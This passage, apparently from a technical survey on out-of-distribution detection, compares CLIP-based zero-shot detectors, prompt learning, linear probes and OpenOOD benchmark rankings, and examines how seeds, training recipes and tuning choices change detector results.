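A detector that learns from a deployment stream sees foreign images only after it is deployed, whereas a large pretrained model has usually been trained on similar ones already. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, and detectors built on it need little or no training of their own. The best of them reaches an AUROC of 96.74% with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. That figure comes from an older group of foreign test sets, so it can't be compared with the OpenOOD results in earlier sections.

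### Matching an image to class names

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors of the same length. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its caption relative to other captions. To classify a photograph, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "this is a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. The user can change the classes by writing new prompts, without retraining the model.

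Like an ordinary classifier, CLIP will match any image to one of the classes. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned it into a detector called maximum concept matching (MCM). If sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the image and the prompt for class i, the score is

MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

and a low value is suspicious. This is MSP with similarities in place of logits, and the temperature τ is normally 1. Suppose there are three classes:

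| Image | Cat | Dog | Horse | MCM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of a cat | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 36.2% |
| Patch of fabric | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 33.9% |

The highest similarity is the same for both images, but the fabric matches all three prompts about equally well, so its MCM score is lower. Both scores are close to one third because CLIP's similarities vary little. At τ = 1, MCM ranks images almost exactly by the gap between their highest and average similarities. This gap is 0.083 for the cat and 0.017 for the fabric.

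Subtracting the average raises the AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 83.59%, for the highest similarity alone, to 90.77%, for MCM. The energy score does even worse than the highest similarity, with 79.57% in later tests, although it beat MSP on all four of OpenOOD's far-OOD benchmarks. The overall level of CLIP's similarities is evidently a weak indicator of whether an image belongs to one of the classes.

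MCM gets worse as the list of classes grows. Ming and colleagues report 99.78% for 10 ImageNet classes, 94.48% for 100 and 90.77% for all 1,000. This is probably because an image from outside those classes has more prompts it could resemble.

### Adding words for everything else

MCM gives CLIP the names of the ID classes but no alternative labels. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, supplied the names of the out-of-distribution classes, which a user rarely knows. They also tried putting "the opposite of" in front of each ID name, which gave an AUROC of only 71.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. ZOC, from *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021), trains a text generator to propose extra labels for each image.

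NegLabel uses one long list of words for all images. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database, and compare each word's text vector with those of the ID class names. They keep the 10,000 words that are farthest from the class names. The distance they use is the 5th percentile over all class names, not the minimum, so that one unusual class name has less influence. The score is the share of the total that goes to the ID classes:

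S(x) = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / [Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(nⱼ/τ)]

where nⱼ is the similarity to the j-th added word and τ is 0.01. NegLabel computes this for 100 groups of 100 words and averages the results, which limits the damage when an added word happens to fit an ID image.

In the example above, suppose the added words are "woven" and "invoice". If the cat photograph has similarities of 0.15 and 0.10 to them, its score stays at almost 100%. If the fabric has similarities of 0.29 and 0.12, its score falls to 14%.

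On ImageNet-1K, NegLabel reached an AUROC of 94.21% and an FPR95 of 25.40%, compared with 90.82% and 43.93% for MCM. NegLabel is also less sensitive to changes of style. With sketches of the ImageNet classes as ID images, its AUROC fell only to 93.59%, while MCM's fell to 82.26%. NegLabel adds up the similarities to all ID class names, so its score is less affected when CLIP confuses one breed of dog with another.

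Choosing distant words rather than random ones adds about two points of AUROC, as 10,000 random WordNet words gave 92.01%. The 100 farthest words alone gave 53.16%, close to chance, while 100 random words gave 90.27%. The farthest words do poorly because they resemble neither in-distribution nor out-of-distribution images.

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, argue that the list still contains words that fit the ID classes. They treat the full word list as a mixture in which a share π of the words fits. If a is the average of exp(n/τ) over the whole list and b is the average over the words that fit, the average over the unrelated words must be

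(a − πb) / (1 − π)

They estimate b by adding a little random noise to the text vectors of the class names, and set π to 0.5. The AUROC rises only to 94.52%, but the FPR95 falls to 22.37%. They also select words differently, preferring typical words to distant ones, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement. Other successors, such as *NegRefine* (2025), also try to clean up the list.

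The source of the words matters more than any of these refinements. The results in the table come from Jiang and colleagues, except for the row on common words, which comes from Peng and colleagues.

| Source of the added words (AUROC, %) | iNaturalist | Textures | Average of four test sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (MCM) | 94.59 | 86.12 | 90.82 |
| WordNet | 99.49 | 90.22 | 94.21 |
| Dictionary of 370,000 English words | 99.23 | 87.77 | 92.84 |
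| English Wikipedia titles | 96.07 | 73.38 | 88.16 |
| Common English words | 86.91 | 83.69 | 89.29 |

With the last two lists, NegLabel does worse than MCM. A list of common words has far fewer plant and animal names than WordNet, which would explain the drop on iNaturalist. Wikipedia titles seldom describe surfaces, which would explain the drop on textures. NegLabel uses no outlier images, but it seems to need words for roughly the kinds of outliers that will appear.

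### Learning the prompt from a few images

Prompt learning adapts CLIP to a task without changing its encoders. CoOp, the standard method, replaces the words "this is a photo of a" with 16 vectors and trains them on a few labeled images per class. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *LoCoOp* that this training pulls the text vector for a class towards everything in the image, including the background. As a result, a photograph from outside the known classes can be mistaken for one of them if its background is similar.

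LoCoOp uses those backgrounds as outliers. CLIP's image encoder produces a separate feature vector for each of 14 × 14 regions, and LoCoOp compares each region with all 1,000 class names. If the correct class is not among the 200 best matches, it counts the region as background. The loss is

L = L_class − λH(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the class probabilities for a background region and λ is 0.25. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable, so the second term has the same aim as outlier exposure, with all its outliers cut from ID images.

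The detection score comes from *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which adds the best match of any single region to the MCM score of the whole image. Without training, this score gives an AUROC of 90.83% on ImageNet-1K. With 16 training images per class, CoOp raises the AUROC to 91.82% and LoCoOp raises it to 93.52%. With one image per class, LoCoOp reaches 92.14%, but CoOp drops to 90.25%, slightly below the result without training.

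### Linear probes and DINOv2

DINOv2 was trained on images without captions or labels, so it has no text encoder and can't classify images from class names alone. The usual solution is a linear probe, a single output layer trained with cross-entropy on the frozen network's features for the labeled ID images. This layer produces logits, so MSP, energy and other post-hoc scores work as they do on any classifier.

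Zhang and colleagues compared a DINOv2 probe, CLIP given only class names, and a supervised network trained on ImageNet-1K. All three were ViT-Base transformers, and all used MSP and the largest logit, scores that also work with CLIP. CLIP was substantially better than the supervised network on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets, but neither was clearly better on the near-OOD sets. The DINOv2 probe beat the supervised network in every detection test and in ID accuracy. The paper shows these results in a chart, without exact figures. DINOv2 and CLIP had also seen far more images than the supervised network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

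A second comparison, *Mysteries of the Deep* by Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), is less favorable to DINOv2. It tested seven pretrained image models on the older test sets, and DINOv2 started with a notably higher FPR95 than most. The two papers used different foreign images and emphasized different measures, so DINOv2's advantage may not carry over between setups.

In Ming and colleagues' own table, the energy score on a linear CLIP probe reaches 93.50% with the large ViT-L/14 model, ahead of MCM at 91.49%. Their claim that MCM outperforms methods that require training therefore holds for MSP on the same probe, which reaches 85.68%, but not for energy. With the smaller ViT-B/16, energy on the probe reaches 92.26%, about the same as LoCoOp with one image per class.

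### Inner layers and the best recent results

Meza De la Jara and colleagues improve MCM by also using CLIP's inner layers. They pass an inner layer's features through CLIP's final projection, compare the result with the class prompts, and average the MCM scores of up to five layers, always including the last. To choose the layers, they score unlabeled ID images with each combination and keep the one whose histogram of scores has the lowest entropy, meaning that the ID scores are most tightly bunched. This selection requires no outliers, but tightly bunched ID scores aren't guaranteed to be far from the scores of outliers.

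With ViT-B/16, this raised the average AUROC from 90.83% to 93.54%. Most of the gain came from textures, where AUROC rose from 86.18% to 94.84%, while on SUN, a collection of scenes, it fell from 92.57% to 89.69%. With the larger ViT-L/14, the average hardly changed (91.66% to 91.70%).

The same averaging also helps detectors that use added words. The best result comes from combining the averaging with CSP, a 2024 method that expands NegLabel's pool of words.

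| Detector on CLIP ViT-B/16 | Needs besides the class names | AUROC, % | FPR95, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCM | nothing | 90.77 | 42.74 |
| Energy on a linear probe | labeled ID images | 92.26 | 35.92 |
| LoCoOp | 16 labeled images per class | 93.52 | 28.66 |
| MCM with inner layers | unlabeled ID images | 93.54 | 30.70 |
| NegLabel | word list | 94.21 | 25.40 |
| Peng and colleagues' method | word list | 94.52 | 22.37 |
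| CSP | word list | 95.76 | 17.51 |
| CSP with inner layers | word list, unlabeled ID images | 96.74 | 15.52 |

Peng and colleagues call their 2026 method the new state of the art, but their main comparison leaves out CSP, which they cite and which scores higher on the same test sets.

Model size makes a modest difference. NegLabel's AUROC rises from 92.97% with CLIP's ResNet-50 to 94.47% with ViT-L/14, and Peng and colleagues' method reaches 95.01% with ViT-L/14 and larger input images. But small gaps between papers mean little, because three of these papers report 90.58%, 91.49% and 91.66% for plain MCM on ViT-L/14. That spread is more than three times the AUROC gain of Peng and colleagues' method over NegLabel.

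All the figures in the table are averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. OpenOOD's far-OOD group has OpenImage-O instead of SUN and Places. CSP's 96.74% and AdaSCALE's 97.27% on ResNet-50 are therefore averages over different sets of images, and it is unclear which detector would score higher on either group.

The near-OOD results can be roughly compared with OpenOOD's, because Meza De la Jara and colleagues used the same two datasets. MCM averaged 68.12%, LoCoOp 69.81% and MCM with inner layers 75.71%. MSP, a much older baseline, has 76.02% on OpenOOD's ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP's strength is rejecting images of quite different things, and these detectors show no advantage over MSP when the OOD classes are close to the ID ones.

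### Has the model already seen the outliers?

None of these detectors trains on a set of outlier images, so they meet the loosest of the rules in the background section. Ming and colleagues make a stronger claim for MCM, calling it "OOD-agnostic" because it needs no information about foreign images. Their definition of OOD, like the one for CLIP in the background section, depends only on the classes the user names, not on the pretraining data.

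The objection, also raised there, is that CLIP has very likely seen the foreign subjects already. NegLabel relies on this, since the word "woven" can match a picture of fabric only if CLIP has learned what woven things look like.

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested whether seeing a class in pretraining helps a network detect it as out-of-distribution. They fitted linear probes for other datasets to networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, and used held-out ImageNet photographs as out-of-distribution inputs. The networks had seen other images of these classes in pretraining. The table shows MSP's results with CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

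| Pretraining on ImageNet-1K (AUROC, %) | Foreign: 30 ImageNet classes | Foreign: CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 79.98 | 73.88 |
| ResNet-50, without labels (MoCo v2) | 49.23 | 69.22 |
| ViT-S, with labels | 89.54 | 75.68 |
| ViT-S, without labels (DINO) | 56.62 | 73.29 |

All four networks had seen the ImageNet classes, yet their results range from chance to nearly 90%, so earlier exposure doesn't guarantee good detection. Miyai and colleagues suggest that pretraining with labels gathers each class into a tight cluster outside the regions of the new ID classes. Without labels, they suggest, the images of a class are more scattered, and some land inside those regions. This is plausible, but they support it with a schematic drawing rather than measured positions.

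CLIP behaved like the networks trained without labels. With a probe for CIFAR-100 on its ViT-B/16 model, it detected the ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 68.04%, compared with 93.42% for a supervised network. CLIP did well in OpenOOD, but the setup there was different, with class names and no probe.

The information was still in the features. When Miyai and colleagues dropped the probe and applied KNN to the pretrained features, MoCo v2 rose from 49.23% to 100.00%. The perfect score is suspect because CIFAR photographs are tiny and become blurry when enlarged to the network's input size, so KNN may have separated blurred images from sharp ones. With Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs, as the ID data, MoCo v2 rose from 85.36% to 96.36%, a large gain without that flaw. The blur also complicates comparing the table's two columns, because the CIFAR-10 images are as blurry as the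 ID images and the ImageNet images are not.

These experiments compare ways of pretraining on the same data, so they don't measure how much the overlap raises a detector's score. The large gain that Mahalanobis++ got from ImageNet-21K pretraining, described in the section on distances, is more direct evidence. But a larger training set also improves features overall, and that comparison can't separate this benefit from the effect of having seen the test categories. The overlap is clearest in the near-OOD group, where SSB-hard takes all its categories from ImageNet-21K. A network pretrained on all of ImageNet-21K has trained on labeled examples of those "unknown" classes.

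A direct test would remove every picture of certain categories, such as plants and fabrics, from the pretraining data, retrain the model, and compare how well it detects those categories with how well a model trained without the same number of unrelated pictures does. None of the CLIP papers discussed here reports such an experiment, which would require training CLIP at least twice. Changing NegLabel's word list is a partial substitute that requires no retraining, since it removes names from the list but leaves the pictures in the pretraining data. AUROC on iNaturalist fell from 99.49% to 86.91% when the list contained only common words.

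## The OpenOOD table: one benchmark, several winners

The CLIP detectors are hard to rank against the ResNet-50 methods because researchers tested them on different foreign images. OpenOOD runs every method on the same test sets. Zhang and colleagues compared 30 methods that train without real outliers and found that none consistently beats the others. On far-OOD images, a different method leads on each of the four ID datasets.

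The table shows the leaders and some well-known competitors, with MSP as the baseline. The average covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. The worst rank is a method's lowest place on any of the four datasets, among all outlier-free methods with a result on that dataset.

| Far-OOD AUROC, % | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Average of first three | Worst rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
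| RotPred | 96.62 | 88.40 | 92.56 | 90.00 | 92.53 | 10 |
| G-ODIN | 95.51 | 85.67 | 92.33 | 85.51 | 91.17 | 18 |
| LogitNorm | 96.74 | 81.53 | 93.04 | 91.54 | 90.44 | 7 |
| NPOS | 94.07 | 82.29 | 94.49 | not tested | 90.28 | 5 (three datasets) |
| KNN | 92.96 | 82.40 | 93.16 | 90.18 | 89.51 | 9 |
| ViM | 93.48 | 81.70 | 91.26 | 92.68 | 88.81 | 9 |
| CIDER | 94.71 | 80.49 | 90.66 | 92.18 | 88.62 | 15 |
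| RMDS | 92.20 | 82.92 | 88.06 | 86.38 | 87.73 | 22 |
| ReAct | 90.42 | 80.39 | 92.31 | 93.67 | 87.71 | 16 |
| MSP | 90.73 | 77.76 | 90.13 | 85.23 | 86.21 | 20 |
| ASH | 78.49 | 80.58 | 93.90 | 95.74 | 84.32 | 24 |

### The winner under each rule

LogitNorm has the highest single result, 96.74% on CIFAR-10, just ahead of RotPred. The highest single result is a poor way to choose a winner, because it favors whichever method does best on the easiest dataset, and no method reaches 90% on CIFAR-100.

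RotPred has the highest average over the three datasets other than ImageNet-1K, at 92.53%. G-ODIN, at 91.17%, comes first only in tables that omit RotPred, such as the one in the *RankOOD* paper. On ImageNet-1K, G-ODIN ranks 18th of 26 methods. ASH ranks first there, followed by ReAct and ViM, but its average over the other three datasets is below MSP's.

LogitNorm wins again by worst rank, never placing below seventh. NPOS never places below fifth, but it has no ImageNet-1K result. The plain energy score does surprisingly well, with a worst rank of 14th, which is better than that of CIDER, ReAct, G-ODIN or ASH. But ranks can exaggerate small differences. On CIFAR-100, only 1.08 points separate fourth place from eighth, and some of those differences could disappear with another set of training runs.

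RotPred has the highest average AUROC across the four datasets, at 91.90%, followed by LogitNorm at 90.71%. But LogitNorm beats RotPred on three of them, by 0.12, 0.48 and 1.54 points, while RotPred leads by 6.87 points on CIFAR-100. Averaging AUROCs gives the most influence to the dataset where the methods differ most. Averaging ranks instead puts LogitNorm slightly ahead, at 4.25 against 4.5.

For someone with a particular classifier in mind, the column closest to it is more useful than any of these averages. The worst rank makes more sense for someone who must choose a detector before knowing what data it will run on.

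The ranking also depends on the measure. On ImageNet-200, ASH has a higher AUROC than LogitNorm, but *RankOOD* lists a worse FPR95 for ASH (27.29%) than for LogitNorm (26.11%). On near-OOD images, the leaders are RotPred on CIFAR-10, the largest logit on CIFAR-100, MSP with a fitted temperature on ImageNet-200, and ASH on ImageNet-1K. Only ASH, on ImageNet-1K, leads on both near-OOD and far-OOD images for the same dataset. On CIFAR-100, RotPred is the clear far-OOD winner but is almost four points below MSP on near-OOD images.

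Full-spectrum detection, which adds blurred and stylized images to the ID side, changes the ranking again. On ImageNet-1K, it lowers MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 76.02% to 60.79%. MOS, a training method that sorts the classes into groups, starts behind MSP at 72.85% but drops only to 66.17%, which puts it more than five points ahead.

### Why the order changes between datasets

Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of a clear winner partly on inconsistent evaluation in earlier work. That inconsistency may have led researchers to design methods for different kinds of data, but it can't directly explain why the ranking changes within a table where every method is run on the same tests.

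An older comparison offers a better explanation. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested MSP, ODIN and the last-layer Mahalanobis distance. They describe each as having been presented as the leading method, although Hendrycks and Gimpel had presented MSP as a baseline. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as ID data and seven datasets as OOD data, which gave 16 ID-OOD pairs after they excluded those with overlapping classes. They trained every network the same way and used no OOD images to choose settings.

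| Pairs won, out of 16 | All training data | 10% of training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ODIN against MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis against MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis against ODIN | 12 | 3 |

None of the three wins on every pair, which is the paper's main claim. With all the training data, though, Mahalanobis usually beats ODIN, and ODIN usually beats MSP. The results with less data support the title better, because Mahalanobis then loses most of its comparisons with ODIN.

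Tajwar and colleagues attribute this reversal to the covariance matrix. Their ResNet-34 has 512 features, so the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 provides only 5,000 images to estimate them.

They also propose POD, a detector for small datasets that doesn't use a covariance matrix. It averages the squared distances from an input's features to those of several training images in each class, and takes the smallest average as the score. Each average equals the squared distance to the mean of those images' features plus a constant for that class, so POD is close to a Mahalanobis detector without the covariance. With a tenth of the data, POD beat Mahalanobis on 10 of the 16 pairs but lost to ODIN on 13.

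Even when ODIN and Mahalanobis were tuned on OOD images, neither was consistently better. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 11 pairs with all the data and on 6 with a tenth of it.

Tajwar and colleagues' full-data results also conflict with OpenOOD's, where the last-layer Mahalanobis distance does worse than MSP on all four far-OOD benchmarks. They used a different network and different foreign datasets, and they shifted the pixels before scoring, which had helped considerably in the original Mahalanobis experiments. Any of these differences could account for the conflict, so a count of wins is hard to interpret without the list of dataset pairs it covers.

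### Two toy datasets

Tajwar and colleagues built two simple datasets to show that neither confidence nor distance is always the better signal. In the first, the foreign points are far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has 100%. In the second, the foreign points are close to the boundary and to a few unusual training points. MSP has an AUROC of 100%, and the distance has 32.5%.

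For example, suppose the input is a single number x, one class has negative values, the other has positive values, and the classifier's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|x|)).

| Training examples | Test input | Confidence | Distance to nearest example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3, −2, 2, 3 | 2.5 (ID) | 92% | 0.5 |
| −3, −2, 2, 3 | 10 (foreign) | above 99.99% | 7 |
| −10, −7, −4, −1, 1, 4, 7, 10 | 2.5 (ID) | 92% | 1.5 |
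| −10, −7, −4, −1, 1, 4, 7, 10 | 0 (foreign) | 50% | 1 |

With the first training set, the foreign input gets higher confidence than the ID input, so only distance detects it. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks have this same failure. With the second, the training examples are so spread out that the foreign input is closer to one of them than the ID input is, so only its low confidence identifies it as foreign.

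Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the general problem is too broad and that researchers should study more specific settings. Their examples support the weaker conclusion that no detector using only confidence or only distance can always win. A detector that flags inputs for either low confidence or large distance could catch both foreign inputs. ViM combines similar signals and never places below ninth in the OpenOOD table. But KNN, which uses distance alone, never places below ninth either, so the table is weak evidence for combining signals.

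### Settings chosen on real outliers

None of the 30 methods trains on real outliers, but Zhang and colleagues use real outliers to choose settings. For a post-hoc method, OpenOOD can try a list of values and keep the one with the highest AUROC on a validation set of ID and OOD images. This search is off by default, so two people can run the same detector on the same network and get different results if only one of them turns it on.

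The validation outliers for CIFAR are 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies a near-OOD test set. For ImageNet, they come from OpenImage-O, one of the far-OOD test sets. Zhang and colleagues keep the validation and test categories separate, but because the images come from the same collection, tuning favors near-OOD detection on CIFAR and far-OOD detection on ImageNet.

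This probably isn't the main reason ASH does so well on ImageNet and so badly on CIFAR-10, since it does badly on CIFAR-10 even with its best settings.

The choice of validation outliers can still change the order of the methods. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several recent detectors on different outlier sets and measured FPR95 on OpenOOD's test sets. With both a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18, the results for a single detector varied so much that the ranking could change.

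They propose making the validation outliers from the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, one could remove trucks and frogs, train a new network on the other eight classes, and use the trucks and frogs as outliers. Their method repeats this with N random choices of removed classes and draws S validation samples for each. It then looks for the detector settings φ that minimize the average loss

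ℓ(φ) = (1/NS) Σᵢ Σⱼ L(φ; fᵢ, Dᵢⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the i-th retrained network, Dᵢⱼ is one of its validation samples, and L can be the FPR95 or the negative AUROC. The final detector applies the chosen settings to the original network, trained on all ten classes. The number of classes to remove is also a setting, which the method selects by comparing the losses on fresh samples.

Mondal and colleagues compared their method with tuning on Gaussian noise and on adversarially altered in-distribution images. Their method consistently did better for detectors with many settings, but all the methods did about equally well for detectors with few. Neither noise nor altered images was reliably better than the other.

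The main drawback is the extra training. A post-hoc detector normally needs none, but this procedure trains N networks for every number of removed classes tested. It also depends on settings suited to removed classes, which resemble the training data, working for very different inputs. ViM's results give some reason to doubt this, since on ImageNet-1K it does much better than MSP on far-OOD images but worse on near-OOD ones.

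### Time and memory

AUROC also doesn't measure how long each detector takes. Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on batches of 200 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and a single GPU. MSP, the largest logit and ReAct add almost nothing to the network's own running time. They report that more elaborate methods, including RotPred, ASH, KNN and CIDER, can increase running time by orders of magnitude.

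Two of the four far-OOD leaders, RotPred and ASH, are therefore in the slow group. RotPred is hard to speed up because it has to process the rotated copies. ASH only has to find and edit the largest activations, which should be quick compared with running a ResNet-50, so a better implementation might be much faster.

Zhang and colleagues also list the Mahalanobis detector, KNN and CIDER among the methods that need a lot of memory, although the Mahalanobis detector needs far less than KNN.

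For a system that processes video or runs on a small device, this overhead could matter more than a point or two of AUROC. LogitNorm is attractive for such systems because, after training, it works with a score that takes as little computation as MSP.

### How current the leaderboard is

OpenOOD's public leaderboard went online in June 2023, and as of January 2026 the launch was still the only news on its website. The site advertises more than 35 methods and their combinations. Combining methods can also change the winner. For example, ASH with PixMix training beats NPOS on ImageNet-200.

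The software has changed more than the website shows. Its last numbered release was on June 27, 2023, and its last announcement, in November 2024, was that a journal had accepted the OpenOOD v1.5 paper. Yet by June 2026, *OpenOOD* listed more than 60 supported methods, including SCALE, AdaSCALE and ASCOOD, but not Mahalanobis++, VNS or RankOOD. Researchers have to request a place on the leaderboard through the code repository, so a method can be in the software without an official ranking.

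Newer methods have already passed three of the four leaders in the published table. ASCOOD did so on both CIFAR datasets, and AdaSCALE did so on ImageNet-1K. These results come from separate papers, each with its own choice of settings, and the ImageNet-1K result again depends on a single trained network.

Websites that collect results from papers can add further errors. Wizwand's *far ood detection* page lists G-ODIN as the state of the art for the three-dataset average and ASH for ImageNet-200, although RotPred and NPOS have better results in OpenOOD's own table. It also repeats the G-ODIN average with "TinyImageNet" in place of ImageNet-200. The *RankOOD* paper has the same omissions and naming mistake, so Wizwand probably took the figures from it.

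Wizwand's *OOD Detection on ImageNet-1K Far-OOD 1.0 (test)* ranks SCALE first among nine methods, all with results dated September 2023. It leaves out ViM, which would be fourth, and AdaSCALE, which would be first.

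## Repeating the comparison with other seeds, trained models and medical images

OpenOOD runs every post-hoc method on the same few classifiers, so part of a method's score may come from how well it happens to suit them. Several groups have repeated the comparison with other seeds, training recipes and kinds of images, and the detectors' ranking changed each time.

### Ten copies of the same network

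Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same network ten times, changing only the seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. They used a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and MobileNet-v2, a small network, for CIFAR-100.

They compared seven detectors. MSP, the largest logit and energy use the network's outputs. KNN, the Mahalanobis distance and two versions of the local outlier factor (LOF) use its features. LOF compares the density of training features around an input with the density around its neighbours. The table shows each detector's average AUROC over the ten seeds and, in brackets, the gap between its best and worst seed.

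| AUROC, % (best minus worst seed) | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KNN | 76.84 (50.02) | 64.27 (24.13) | 65.20 (23.03) |
| Mahalanobis | 78.30 (23.01) | 63.94 (21.53) | 70.52 (20.44) |
| LOF, Euclidean distance | 82.96 (27.81) | 60.15 (13.09) | 76.23 (11.50) |
| MSP | 85.77 (3.28) | 85.87 (1.34) | 78.11 (15.06) |
| Largest logit | 84.35 (4.76) | 87.74 (1.28) | 82.47 (17.37) |
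| Energy | 84.27 (4.77) | 87.77 (1.29) | 82.92 (17.98) |

The classifiers' accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points across seeds for both networks. But KNN's AUROC on house numbers varied by 50 points, and KNN ranked anywhere from first to last among the seven detectors. Since AUROC can't exceed 100%, KNN must have scored below chance on its worst seed.

Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining leaves the boundaries between the classes roughly where they were but rearranges the features on either side. Feature-based detectors have to model how the training features are distributed, and for this ResNet they must do so in about 2,000 dimensions with only 5,000 images per class. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results but fits the last column less well, because with MobileNet the energy score varied more than LOF did.

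Their experiment on text contradicts it more directly. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, with eight seeds to sort news articles into world, sports and business, and used science and technology articles as foreign inputs. Accuracy was again stable, at 97.49% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. This time MSP's AUROC varied by 35.68 points and energy's by 23.18, compared with 14.76 for KNN and 8.27 for the Mahalanobis distance. The text results support the general warning about seeds, but not the claim that scores based on logits are the stable ones.

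### Other implementations, data splits and stopping times

The name of an architecture does not fully specify a network. Szyc and colleagues trained three public versions of ResNet-101 or ResNet-110, all adapted to small images, on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy ranged from 92.91% to 94.50%. With images of house numbers as the outliers, the largest logit scored 88.99%, 80.05% and 70.13% across the three versions, while KNN scored 92.54%, 93.61% and 88.94%. They trained only one network per version, so the seed could account for some of the difference. But the largest logit's scores differed by up to 19 points, about four times the gap between its best and worst seeds in the earlier experiment.

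They also pooled the training and test images and re-split them at random ten times. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and house numbers as OOD, every detector's AUROC varied by more than 10 points across the splits.

Next they ran the detectors after every pass through the training data. Even after accuracy had settled, the AUROC on house numbers kept jumping from one pass to the next, which changed the order of the detectors. With the other CIFAR dataset as the foreign set, the AUROC was much steadier and the order did not change.

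The choice of foreign images made little difference by comparison, with the AUROC varying by only about one point across 100 random samples of 10,000 images from the same dataset. More training runs would therefore make the comparison more reliable, but a larger sample of house-number images would help little.

### Why OpenOOD's runs agree better

Results vary far less across OpenOOD's three training runs. Even ASH's unusually large standard deviation on CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets is only 2.58 points, and most strong methods have standard deviations near or below one point.

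Averaging explains part of the gap. Szyc and colleagues report results on single foreign datasets, while OpenOOD averages four far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10. In the seed experiment, KNN had a standard deviation of 14.89 points on house numbers. If it varied as much on house numbers in OpenOOD, and not at all on the other three sets, the average would still have a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Assuming normally distributed results, three runs would show a standard deviation below one point only about 7% of the time. Averaging and luck therefore probably don't fully explain why KNN varies so little in OpenOOD.

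The networks are a more likely cause. OpenOOD's ResNet-18 has 512 features and trains for a fixed 100 passes through the training data. Szyc and colleagues mostly used a ResNet-152, which has four times as many features, and stopped training when the loss had not fallen for ten passes. Runs with different seeds could therefore stop at different points, and Szyc and colleagues had found that AUROC on house numbers fluctuates between passes.

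The ResNets in the seed experiment also seem to have had unusually poor features for this task. KNN averaged 64.27% on CIFAR-100 there, but 90.5% on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 in the first version of OpenOOD. In the experiment with random data splits, the ResNets were more accurate (94.41% against 92.73%), KNN averaged 86.66% on house numbers, and its gap was 12 points instead of 50. The 50-point gap is therefore probably close to a worst case.

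Small leads are still unreliable. Two between KNN and ViM reversed from the first version of OpenOOD to the later version with three runs. On the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, KNN led by 0.1 points in the first version, and ViM leads by 0.5 in the later one. On those for CIFAR-100, ViM led by 0.2 points at first, and KNN leads by 0.7 in the later version.

OpenOOD's deviations come from three runs with the same code and training recipe, so they also don't measure how results change when someone trains the same architecture differently. One of Szyc and colleagues' results suggests that the training recipe matters a great deal. The energy score's AUROC on house numbers was 29.08% when they trained the CIFAR-10 ResNet with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and 93.45% when they used random cropping and padding.

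### Fifty-six ways to train a ResNet-50

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this on ImageNet-1K by running 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained in different ways. The networks are the original, 22 trained with various kinds of data augmentation, 15 from a series on adversarial training, ten trained with modern recipes for high accuracy, seven that learned features by contrastive or self-supervised methods, and one with frozen random filters.

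The foreign images came from eight test sets in four categories. The near and far categories match OpenOOD's. The "extreme" category contains handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and the "synthetic" category contains simple artificial images.

To find out what the AUROC depends on, Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which divides the total variation in a set of results among its possible causes. A small made-up example shows how it works:

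| AUROC, % | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector 1 | 95 | 75 |
| Detector 2 | 85 | 85 |

Both detectors average 85%, so the choice of detector explains none of the variation by itself. Network A averages 10 points more than network B, which accounts for half of the variation. The other half is an interaction between detector and network, since detector 1 does better than detector 2 on network A but worse on network B. A leaderboard that used only network A would put detector 1 ahead by 10 points.

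The real results break down as follows.

| Source of variation in AUROC | Share, % |
| --- | --- |
| OOD category | 34.22 |
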